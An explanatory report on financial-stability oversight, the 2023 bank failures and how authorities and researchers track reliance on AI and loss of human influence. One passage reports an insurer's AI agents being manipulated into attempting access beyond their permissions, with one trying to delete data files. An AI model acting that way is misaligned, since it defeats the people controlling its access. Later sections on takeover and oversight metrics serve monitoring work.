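Many of these delays stem from the bias towards inaction, which arises because the drawbacks of a precaution are immediate and nobody can see the crisis it averted.

If a precaution lowered the yearly chance of a crisis from 5 to 3 percent, about 74 decades in 100 would pass without a crisis, up from about 60. This is a large benefit, but an official who has just lived through a quiet decade cannot tell whether the precaution prevented a crisis. A critic can always say that the precaution was unnecessary, and will usually be right, because about 60 of the 74 quiet decades would have been quiet anyway.

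The same calculation explains why resistance grows over time. Right after a crisis, people remember the harm caused by doing nothing, but fifteen years later they mostly see the burden of the rules. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) found this pattern among FSB members, which had carried out the reforms agreed soon after 2008 most fully and the more recent ones unevenly.

Waiting can be the right response to a warning, since most alarms from an indicator such as the credit-to-GDP gap are false. But officials are biased towards waiting because they bear the blame for a needless precaution alone and share the blame for a missed crisis with nearly everyone. A comply-or-explain rule corrects this a little by recording who decided to do nothing and when. The positive neutral buffer goes further, since banks build it up without anyone having to argue that a boom is dangerous.

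Officials can show that some measures restrain lending more easily than they can show that those measures prevented a crisis. Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven studied 119 countries between 2000 and 2013. Where authorities used macroprudential measures more, credit grew more slowly, especially lending to households. The link was weaker in rich countries with open financial systems, where borrowers seemed to turn to lenders abroad. Authorities tend to tighten when credit is already growing fast, so such studies probably understate the effect.

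A 2017 study of Spain by Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues gives a different reason for acting early. Spain's rule that banks set aside provisions in good times, which IMF staff had praised, did little to slow the boom. But in the crisis, a bank whose buffer was one percentage point larger lent about 9 percentage points more to its business customers than a comparable bank. Spain still had a severe banking crisis, so the buffers were useful but far too small.

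### The argument over 2023

Signature Bank in New York closed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and on 19 March the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, one of the 30 banks on the FSB's list of the most systemically important. No general collapse followed. According to the FSB's review, the post-crisis reforms helped shield the world's banks from a more severe crisis. In November 2025, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 leaders that the big shocks of recent years had not destroyed financial stability and that the supply of credit had mostly held up.

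The claim about 2023 is plausible. Banks entered that year with much more capital than in 2007, and many depositors who left small American banks moved to large ones, which suggests they trusted the large banks. But the review makes the claim in a passage about the revised capital standards of 2017. Members were not due to apply those standards until January 2023, and many had not yet adopted them, so most of the credit must belong to the earlier rules. Silicon Valley Bank was exempt from the main international liquidity rule because the United States applied it only to larger or more complex banks.

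Critics point to how much the governments had to intervene. American authorities guaranteed every deposit at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans against the face value of bonds. The Swiss authorities provided large public guarantees instead of using the plan they had prepared for winding up Credit Suisse. The bank had met its capital and liquidity requirements days earlier. In the 2024 edition of *The Bankers' New Clothes*, the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that the reforms left banks with far too little capital and that rescues remain the normal response.

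By the FSB's own test, the critics have the stronger case. Quarles, who led the review, wrote in its foreword that a key sign of progress is how often authorities have to provide extraordinary support, which "should be rare, if not entirely unnecessary". Central banks stepped in during the market panic of March 2020, in Britain in 2022, and in the United States and Switzerland in 2023. Four large interventions in about three years are hard to describe as rare, even though these episodes were much less damaging than 2008 and the first began with a pandemic.

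### The FSB in 2026

Quarles had attended the Forum for the US Treasury when the Treasury wanted communication rather than commitments. Two decades later, his review described a "worrisome slowdown" in carrying out what members had agreed. The Basel Committee wrote its first set of post-crisis bank rules by 2010, but nearly 20 years will have passed before all members apply the complete package. As of October 2025, Britain planned to adopt the last part in 2027, and the United States had not set a date.

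The review also shows how little the FSB can verify. By 2022, all its members had reported having a framework for macroprudential oversight. Quarles's team noted that it had not checked these reports, and that FSAPs and peer reviews before 2018 had found that significant further work might be needed.

When Bailey became chair of the FSB, he made better surveillance the first of his priorities (Bailey, 2025, *FSB Chair’s letter To G20 Finance Ministers And Central Bank Governors*). That October, he announced that the FSB would shift its effort from writing policy to getting members to carry it out. The vulnerability assessments and the Early Warning Exercise continue under the 2026 work programme, according to Starling Insights.

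The United States, the most powerful member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), still limits what the board does. In July 2025 the FSB paused further policy work on climate risk while the United States was withdrawing from the subject, according to a news report carried by 106.5 The Buzz. The United States, which wanted lighter regulation, then took over the chair of the G20 for 2026. Jones (2025), in *G20 financial watchdog backs modernising regulations*, listed modernising the rules among the FSB's main priorities for that year. FSB members have since discussed cost-benefit analysis and how to fit rules to the size of a firm. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, a speech in July 2026, Bowman presented American changes to bank capital rules as an example of this approach. Modernisation could remove useless rules, but a cost-benefit analysis of a precaution has to put a figure on crises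 that did not happen, and is likely to undercount them.

The warnings have become more urgent. In August 2026, Bailey told the G20 that markets remained open to a disorderly correction that could spread across borders. He pointed to government debt, private credit and high asset prices. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) records that the October letter repeated the concerns about government bonds and private credit and added reports on several subjects, including AI. One of the reports found that some members still lacked a proper public source of temporary funding for a failing large bank, an event the Forum's members first discussed planning for in 2000. The second part of the implementation review, also delivered in October, looked at how the FSB, which still has no power to compel its members, could design policies they are more likely to carry out.

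## How financial authorities track AI today

Finance is the one part of the economy where macroprudential authorities already try to monitor reliance on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) first studied AI in 2017. In 2024 it identified four main vulnerabilities: dependence on a few outside suppliers, similar models that make markets move together, cyberattacks, and models that firms understand or control poorly. South Africa, which chaired the G20 in 2025, asked how authorities could monitor these vulnerabilities. The FSB responded that October with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

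Financial authorities also watch the separate danger that AI companies' shares and debt pose to banks and investors. The FSB (2026) warned in August that borrowing by investors, high valuations and optimism about AI could together amplify a fall in markets. At its November meeting, it added that the surge in debt behind AI investment could lead to defaults if AI earns less than expected, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026). A fall in AI-related shares like that of autumn 2026 costs investors money but doesn't stop any bank's AI systems from working.

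The two dangers can occur together if an AI company goes bankrupt, because its lenders lose money and its customers may lose a service. The dangers still need different precautions, because extra capital helps a bank absorb a bad loan to an AI company but does little if the bank loses the AI service that runs its fraud checks.

### What authorities collect

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how financial firms use AI, mostly through questionnaires. Many also used public data or regular supervisory reports, and some bought figures from private companies. Most of these exercises were voluntary, which may bias the results, since a firm that gets its competitive edge from AI has a reason not to disclose it.

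Fewer than half of the respondents collected such data every year, and none did so more often. Central banks get credit figures every quarter, though credit grows much more slowly than AI use.

The authorities also had no common definition of AI. Some used the OECD's or the European Union's, others had written their own, and a few had none. Banks also differ in how they report models they have bought and adapted. Some report them as third-party models and others as internally developed, so two banks that have done the same thing can give opposite answers about their dependence on suppliers.

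Public statistics come out faster but have other faults. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau publishes a survey that asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and whether they expect to within six months. Its coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven, although those matter most for systemic risk. Patents are a worse guide, because a bank can rent AI tools such as chatbots without patenting anything. The most systemically important American banks filed over 1,400 AI-related applications in ten years. AI's share of all their applications levelled off in the last three of those years, but their reliance on AI may have kept growing.

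### Indicators of adoption and of danger

The FSB proposed a long list of indicators, some direct and some proxies. Direct indicators are meant to measure a vulnerability itself, while proxies measure something that tends to occur alongside it. The table lists the main indicators and a limitation of each group.

| Subject | Proposed indicators | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inventories of AI uses, share of firms using AI; as proxies, patents, job advertisements and technology spending | Most do not show whether a firm could manage without AI |
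| Outside suppliers | Share of AI applications from suppliers, critical services that depend on one supplier, systemically important firms that use outside AI for critical operations | Firms judge for themselves what is critical |
| Markets moving together | Firms using each widely used model, statistical links between AI use and price movements, autonomy of trading systems | All are proxies |
| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks, internal incidents, incidents at suppliers | Counts what has already gone wrong |
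| Models and governance | AI's share of all models, faults found by supervisors, degree of automated decision-making | More inspections can produce more recorded faults |
| Fraud and disinformation | Fraud cases involving AI, false news that moves markets, customer complaints | Victims may not know that AI was involved |

The FSB acknowledged that it was hard to connect indicators to particular vulnerabilities, and that indicators from public sources mostly measured adoption. A rising count of AI applications does not show whether a bank can still operate without them, just as American mortgage totals before 2008 did not show the decline in lending standards.

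Authorities know least about correlated behaviour. Few collected data on it, and the FSB said that direct measures, such as stress tests of interacting AI models, did not yet exist. It also found little evidence so far that AI had made markets move together. Counting the firms that use each model is a sensible start, since a shared model could affect them as the shared bond affected the ten banks. But two firms can use the same model and still trade in opposite directions, because they give it different data and instructions. Counting would also miss cases where different models may lead to the same trades because they were trained on similar data.

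A more promising method, mentioned only in a footnote, is to study what happens when an AI tool goes down. The economists Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in share trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. If investors could have replaced the chatbot immediately, trading should have changed little. An outage is therefore a small, unplanned test of reliance that doesn't require a questionnaire, though a short outage can't show how a firm would cope with a long one.

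### Dependence on suppliers

In a case study of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, the FSB divided the supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Few financial firms could afford to build a pre-trained model, so their choice is often between using an outside company's model and not using generative AI at all. The chip market was the most concentrated layer. Some large technology companies work in several layers, so a bank that switches models may still depend on the same cloud provider.

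The best public figures come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

| British financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that outside suppliers provided | 17% | 33% |
| Top three suppliers' share of all model suppliers named | 18% | 44% |

Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, though the rise between them looks rapid. Part of the rise may come from a change of subject, since the 2022 survey covered machine learning and the 2024 survey covered AI in general.

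In 2024 the firms rated only about 16 percent of the AI uses they got from outside suppliers as highly important. Those made up roughly 5 percent of all their AI uses. This fits the FSB's view that firms were still cautious about using generative AI for critical work. But the firms made these ratings themselves, and a firm may not discover how important a system is until it fails.

The FSB recommends three criteria for judging whether a supplier could endanger the financial system: how critical its services are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily customers could replace it. Authorities had made the least progress on the third. The FSB found little evidence that any of them had studied in depth how easily AI services could be replaced, and their surveys generally left out the suppliers.

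To track substitutability, or whether one model could replace another, the FSB suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services, partly using public rankings of models. By the same logic, models whose trained parameters anyone can download reduce the danger, because a bank can run one on its own computers. In July 2025, six of the top 25 models in one such ranking had open-source licences.

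Replacing one AI system with another doesn't reduce reliance on AI. Suppose a lender replaces 200 loan officers with an AI system and signs contracts with three interchangeable model suppliers. Losing any one supplier wouldn't stop its work, so it would do well on indicators of concentration and substitutability, but it still couldn't approve a loan without AI. The number of automated decisions would give some hint of this, but none of the FSB's indicators measures how long a firm would need to bring people back, or whether anyone there still knows how to do the work.

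### How regulators score banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision already scores the world's largest banks in five equally weighted categories, one of which is substitutability. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample.

| Category | What it mainly measures | Bank's share | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 4% | 0.8 |
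| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms | 3% | 0.6 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, securities issues and trading | 10%, capped at 5% | 1.0 |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 2% | 0.4 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and debts | 3% | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 3.4 |

Banks that score 1.3 or more must hold extra capital, which for a score of 3.4 equals 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, and is of little use for judging how likely the bank is to fail.

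Regulators could not apply this formula unchanged to AI suppliers. The Committee capped the substitutability category because it affected the scores of some dominant banks more than intended. Without the cap, the example bank would score 4.4 and need an extra 2.5 percent. The most important consideration for an AI supplier is probably how hard it is to replace, and a cap would hide the dominant suppliers.

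The scores are also relative. If every large bank doubled its lending to other banks, each bank's share, and therefore its score, would stay the same. Similarly, a supplier's share of the market could stay constant while all of its customers came to rely on it far more. Such a formula can identify the most important firms at a given moment, but detecting a slow build-up requires a separate measure of the total.

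### Oversight of critical suppliers

Britain and the European Union have extended part of this approach to technology companies. Under British law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure or disruption could threaten financial stability. The Treasury normally acts on the financial regulators' recommendation and expects to designate only a small number of suppliers (HM Treasury, 2024). It considers how much essential financial services depend on a supplier, how many firms use it, and what kinds of firms they are, but it doesn't combine these factors into a score.

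The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA now jointly check whether these companies can manage and recover from disruption to the services they sell to the financial sector. Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). All four are cloud companies, though some also sell access to AI models.

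The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. European regulators use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider the number and importance of the firms that depend on a supplier, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including cloud providers, data companies and consultancies, but no company that mainly builds AI models.

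These registers come closest so far to showing who depends on whom. They work less well for AI than for cloud computing, because a bank can download an open model without signing a contract. The FSB pointed out that many pre-trained models involve no formal contract, and that a bank has little recourse if free software has a serious bug.

Enforcement is also difficult. As a last resort, European authorities can make financial firms suspend their use of a supplier that ignores recommendations. But the authorities designated the supplier partly because firms would struggle to replace it, so a suspension could cause the disruption they want to prevent.

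### Old sources of risk and new features

The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers asked whether AI creates new kinds of systemic risk or makes known ones worse (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*). They started from five known sources of systemic risk: leverage, exposures that many firms share, close links between firms, services that nobody else can provide, and liquidity mismatch, which arises when a firm finances assets it can't sell quickly with money it may have to repay at short notice. They then ranked 11 features of AI by how much each could add to the risk from these sources.

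The advisers put the difficulty of monitoring AI first. The small number of suppliers came second, because one company's failure can affect everyone, and the use of similar models came third, because it gives firms similar exposures. Excessive trust was fourth. An AI system that performs well in good times encourages people to take more risk and check less, and its success at one task may lead them to trust it with one it cannot do. Speed was fifth, because automated systems can sell into a falling market faster than anyone can stop them. The advisers also thought that customers or investors might rush to withdraw their money if they discovered a flaw in a system they did not understand.

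Excessive trust in AI closely resembles the confidence that grew in the calm years before 2008, so good results from AI should not reassure supervisors much. The ranking is based largely on judgement, because no financial crisis has yet tested it.

The advisers proposed changes to capital and liquidity rules, stronger circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, labels on financial products that use AI, and more staff and technical resources for supervisors. They also wanted AI providers and users to bear a suitable share of the losses when things go wrong. Most of these tools act on financial firms, because the main AI developers lie outside the authority of financial supervisors. (The advisers disclosed that Google's NotebookLM had drafted their executive summary, which they then edited extensively. They could presumably have written it themselves, so this is use of AI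 but hardly reliance on it.)

The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) recommended that authorities map AI-related dependencies across the whole financial system, set minimum resilience standards for the main suppliers, and plan for outages that hit many firms at once. It also recommended that stress tests reflect the speed of AI-based decisions and how those decisions interact.

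Adrian warned against policies that favour a short list of approved suppliers, because such policies would push firms towards the same few companies. Designation could accidentally have the same effect if banks start to see an officially supervised supplier as the safe choice. This is a reason to track whether designated companies gain customers afterwards, though it doesn't make designation a mistake.

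Supervisors increasingly use AI themselves, for example to look for anomalies in banks' data. Adrian thought this could make their work faster and more thorough, but warned that relying too much on automated results could leave blind spots in a crisis. If supervisors used the same models as the banks they inspect, they might share the banks' mistakes, much as IMF staff once shared the assumptions of the central banks they reviewed.

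### Voluntary practices

In June 2026 the FSB turned from what authorities should monitor to what financial firms should do. Its consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), noted that adoption seemed to have accelerated since 2024 and proposed 12 practices. They include giving boards clear responsibility for AI, assessing each use before and after it begins, ensuring effective human oversight, and planning for problems at suppliers. The FSB stressed that the practices were a menu for firms to choose from, not an international standard.

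The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that a firm takes a risk by not adopting AI, for example because it may be worse at detecting fraud. This is a fair point about each firm, but it also gives a careful firm a reason to adopt AI whenever its competitors and criminals do. Advice on good risk management may therefore speed up the growth of reliance across the sector.

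The FSB published the final version on 15 October, with more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB also listed workers' loss of skills as a risk, which comes closer to reliance on AI itself than anything in its 2025 indicators.

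The practices remain voluntary, like the Forum's repeated advice before 2008 that banks should improve their stress tests. They could still help with monitoring, because firms that follow them keep records of how they use AI, and a supervisor could later require firms to submit those records in a common format. Basar reported that the FSB's work on safe adoption will continue in 2027.

Officials have become more worried about sudden disruption. In August, Bailey urged financial firms and technology suppliers to prepare for severe scenarios in which a shared technology fails and disrupts many firms at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). On 30 September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thought technology was making risks to financial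 stability worse and more intertwined.

Whether authorities could use a kill switch on an AI system would depend on how heavily firms relied on it. Switching off a model that supports a few experiments would disrupt little, but if many banks needed the model to approve payments, switching it off would itself cause a serious outage. Officials would probably hesitate in that case, as they have with other disruptive precautions. They would need to know about this reliance beforehand, and they would learn little about it from current indicators.

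### Where the mandate ends

Financial authorities monitor AI to protect the financial system. They cover banks, insurers, investment firms and market infrastructure, and some of the suppliers these depend on. In its 2025 report, the FSB left out AI's longer-term effects on market structure, the wider economy and energy use because their consequences for financial stability were still unclear.

This limit also applies to changes within a bank. If AI takes over most of a bank's lending decisions, supervisors will ask whether the loans are sound, whether the bank treats customers lawfully and whether it can recover from an outage. If so, a financial stability authority has little reason to object that fewer people decide who gets credit. Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, that decline would be one of the most important facts to record. Cecchetti and colleagues did say that complete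 human reliance on AI could lead to a loss of human control, but they discussed such reliance only as a possible future development.

Reliance on AI in other sectors can also disrupt finance. The advisers gave the example of an AI system that runs a power grid or telephone network. If it failed, digital payments and trading could stop, and a financial crisis could quickly follow. A bank supervisor can make a bank prepare for a power cut, but has no authority to ask the grid operator how long it could keep the power on without AI.

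## Measuring reliance on AI across the economy

Statisticians can add up a country's credit because every loan is a sum of money, but reliance on AI has no common unit. If a hospital uses AI to read scans and a ministry uses it to draft letters, the two uses have no obvious total. These facts also don't show how well either institution would manage without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed separate metrics for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. National accounts don't make this distinction, so whatever an AI system earns for a law firm appears in the firm's profit. They would also track how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and what fraction of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. The spending is probably easier to measure, because a company can mark purchases that no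 employee approved. Decisions are harder to attribute if, for example, an executive read an AI system's recommendation for two minutes and accepted it.

For culture, they suggest measuring how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For the state, they suggest tracking the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security services. They would also use the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, though tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers such indicators.

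Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems lack an outside reference point. They also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence, and at what point the loss of influence becomes critical.

### Adoption is not disempowerment

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many people would be glad of the help. The post recommends combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with AI users.

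*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and who has lost a skill without being disempowered. Similarly, a ship's crew with GPS and no sextant relies heavily on GPS, because they could not navigate without it at short notice, but they still choose where to sail. People can also lose influence over a decision without this kind of reliance, as when someone who could have decided alone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner and does what it recommends. Reliance and loss of influence therefore need separate measures.

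Sharma and colleagues tried to measure the loss of influence directly, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in the kind of user who leaves ratings.

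Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. People may not complain about advice that weakens their judgement if they enjoy getting it, which is a problem for another suggestion in the LessWrong post, to count people as more disempowered if they say they are.

The post also suggests testing whether people can predict how a system will behave. An agency could ask its managers to forecast what its AI system would decide in 50 cases, then score the forecasts. Managers who did badly would struggle to steer the system, even if they were satisfied with it.

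### Five seats on a committee

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, try to define influence mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from social choice theory, which studies how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision whenever they agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

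In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens to them as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Three people | Two people and one AI | One person and two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
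| Three | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

With one AI seat, the four people can still decide without the AI even if one of them disagrees. With two, the three remaining people must be unanimous. With three, the AI systems can decide by themselves and the people no longer can. The size of the minimal coalitions stays at three throughout, so it doesn't reflect this change. The average number of people in them falls by 0.6 with each added AI seat, from 3 to 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2. An authority that tracked only this average would see a steady decline and could miss that the third seat gives the AI systems a majority.

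The table treats the AI systems as independent voters. If all three ran on the same model, they might always vote alike, which would make them effectively one voter with a permanent majority. That would leave only one minimal coalition, the structure Moon and Boudreaux identify as the end state of the process. A company whose owner makes every decision also has only one minimal coalition, so a monitor has to look at who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

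AI can also reduce people's influence on a decision without having a vote. Suppose five people choose among three job applicants whom an AI system picked from 200. They never see the other 197. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux describes it as the subtlest mechanism, because people don't know about the options that the AI left out. The committee could detect some of it by drawing up its own shortlists for a sample of vacancies and comparing them with the AI's.

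Most decisions in an economy are made outside committees whose seats can be counted. For these decisions, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

### Steady growth has no gap

An authority tracking a series such as the share of official decisions that AI drafts could copy the credit-to-GDP gap by comparing the series with its long-run trend. But the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which finds the trend, penalises only the trend's distance from the data and bends in the trend line. If the data form a straight line, the trend can match them exactly without penalty, so the gap is zero.

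For example, if AI drafts 10 percent of decisions in the first year and the share then rises by 5 points a year, it reaches 80 percent after 14 years. The gap between the share and its trend is zero throughout. Calculating each year's trend only from the data available by then, as the Basel Committee does, gives the same result because those data also lie on a straight line. Yet an agency that jumped from 2 to 10 percent in a single year could trigger a warning.

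This matters in practice because real adoption figures have been close to a straight line. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the results of the US Census Bureau's business survey. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the share of employer businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent. A straight line fitted to these 24 readings stays within one percentage point of all of them. With the Basel Committee's setting, the filter's trend over so short a period would be practically the same line, so the gap between the share and its trend in early October would have been under one percentage point, even though the share had grown by more than 40 percent in less than a year.

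The method makes more sense for credit, where the trend represents normal growth and the gap represents the excess. With AI, nobody knows how much growth is normal, and steady growth may be exactly what worries an authority. The authority would do better to track the level of reliance itself, but it would then need a way to decide what level is too high.

### Thresholds without past crises

Borio and Lowe could choose a threshold for credit because they had 38 banking crises to test it against. There is no comparable record of crises caused by reliance on AI.

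Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, where they designed indicators of how well a country could withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. The indicators cover a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. Using public data to test the framework on Australia, they found some things the country could improve, such as its stockpiles for health emergencies. But they could not easily say whether its resilience was adequate, because they had no defined standard or scores from other countries to compare it with.

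Small failures could serve as evidence of reliance on AI in place of crises. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to identify which of 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents involved people relying on AI without adequate checking, and counted only those on which all three models agreed. The number of such incidents has grown, but so has the use of AI, and they have made up a sustained share of all reported incidents over the past decade. A lawyer who cites cases invented by AI has certainly relied on it too much, but even a thousand such incidents would not show at what point a court system could no longer function without AI.

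A theoretical model could also suggest a threshold. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, studied how people influence one another's checking. In the simplest version, each person either uses AI unchecked or is careful, and seeing others skip the checks makes skipping them more attractive. If u is the share of people who use AI unchecked, the population settles where

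u = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

In this equation, s is the strength of other people's influence, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ (theta) is how consistently people choose the option that looks better to them. If θ times s is 4 or less, the population can settle at only one level. Above 4, there may be two. For instance, when θ is 10, s is 0.6 and c is 0.3, unchecked use falls to 7 percent if it starts slightly below half and rises to 93 percent if it starts slightly above half.

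That would be a tipping point, but it did not appear in Biswas's fuller simulation of 400 people, whose differences in ability and changing beliefs smoothed the transition. Overreliance still rose considerably when people could see others skipping the checks, and making careful behaviour visible reversed the effect. Biswas built the model to isolate mechanisms, not to make a forecast, so its numbers cannot serve as thresholds for a real workplace, but the results are a reason to measure checking as well as use.

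Governments could also set an absolute limit by judgement. British regulators did this when they set a 15 percent ceiling on large mortgages, although nobody could prove that figure was exactly right. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. But an organisation can easily meet such a requirement by employing people who approve everything.

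Older automation gives some guidance on which kinds of reliance deserve attention. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the calculator, which made people slower at mental arithmetic but caused little concern. Calculators are highly reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and most mistakes do little harm. The authors argue that language models are different because they still make mistakes across many subjects, and because people may lose broader abilities such as critical reasoning and judgement. The concern about mistakes will weaken as the models improve, but the concern about broader abilities will remain, since a person who has lost the habit of judging arguments would have trouble noticing the remaining mistakes.

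### Planting errors

A falling override rate is hard to interpret. People may be overriding AI less often because it makes fewer mistakes, or because they have stopped looking for them. The LessWrong post suggests testing this by sending reviewers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do.

Suppose a benefits agency lets AI draft some of its decisions and has staff review every draft. Each year it secretly adds 100 drafts with known errors to the ones staff review. The figure of 100 is invented.

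| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that AI drafts | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Drafts that reviewers reverse | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Drafts that contain an error (implied) | 10% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Uncaught errors, as share of all decisions (implied) | 0.8% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

In the first year, reviewers reverse 6 percent of the drafts and catch 60 percent of planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, 10 percent of the drafts contain an error, and reviewers miss the errors in 4 percent. AI drafts a fifth of all decisions, so the missed errors affect 0.8 percent of the agency's decisions.

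By the third year, reviewers reverse only one draft in a hundred. Most of the fall in reversals comes from reviewers missing a larger share of errors. The AI's error rate has fallen only from 10 percent to 6.7 percent, but the agency's director could easily take the low reversal rate as proof that the AI has become excellent. If reviewers had continued to catch 60 percent of errors, uncaught errors would have reached about 1.9 percent of decisions instead of 4 percent.

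The agency as a whole may still be making fewer mistakes. If staff who write decisions without AI get 8 percent of them wrong, the total error rate falls from 7.2 percent in the first year to 6.4 percent in the third. Applicants are slightly better off, and monitoring accuracy alone would reveal no problem. But the reviewers have nearly stopped working as a check, so if an update made the AI much worse, they would probably let most of the new errors through.

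The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that reviewers reverse only genuine errors. Neither assumption is quite true in practice. If real errors were twice as hard to spot in the third year, uncaught errors would affect 8.6 percent of decisions. If half the reversals were matters of taste, the figure would be 2 percent. A hundred planted errors is also a small sample. Catching 15 of them is consistent with a true catch rate of about 9 to 23 percent, which puts the AI's error rate at roughly 4 to 11 percent. The drop from 60 to 15 is much too large to be chance, so the agency can be more confident that the catch rate fell than it can be in the exact numbers.

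A commenter under the post liked the idea but pointed out that planted errors mostly test for failures people have already thought of. Planted errors also don't show whether an organisation acts on what its reviewers find. Managers may respond slowly, or not at all because they fear legal liability. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, would have done fairly well on a test of spotting weaknesses, but they were slow to act on the ones they found.

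Reviewers may also have too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents' work. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents and has reorganised itself around them. But any office would face the same problem if it let its agents' output grow faster than its staff.

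### Taking the AI away

Planted errors test whether people can still check an AI system's work. Testing whether they could do the work themselves requires something closer to a bank stress test, in which an organisation switches off its AI for a set period and records how much it can still do. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so.

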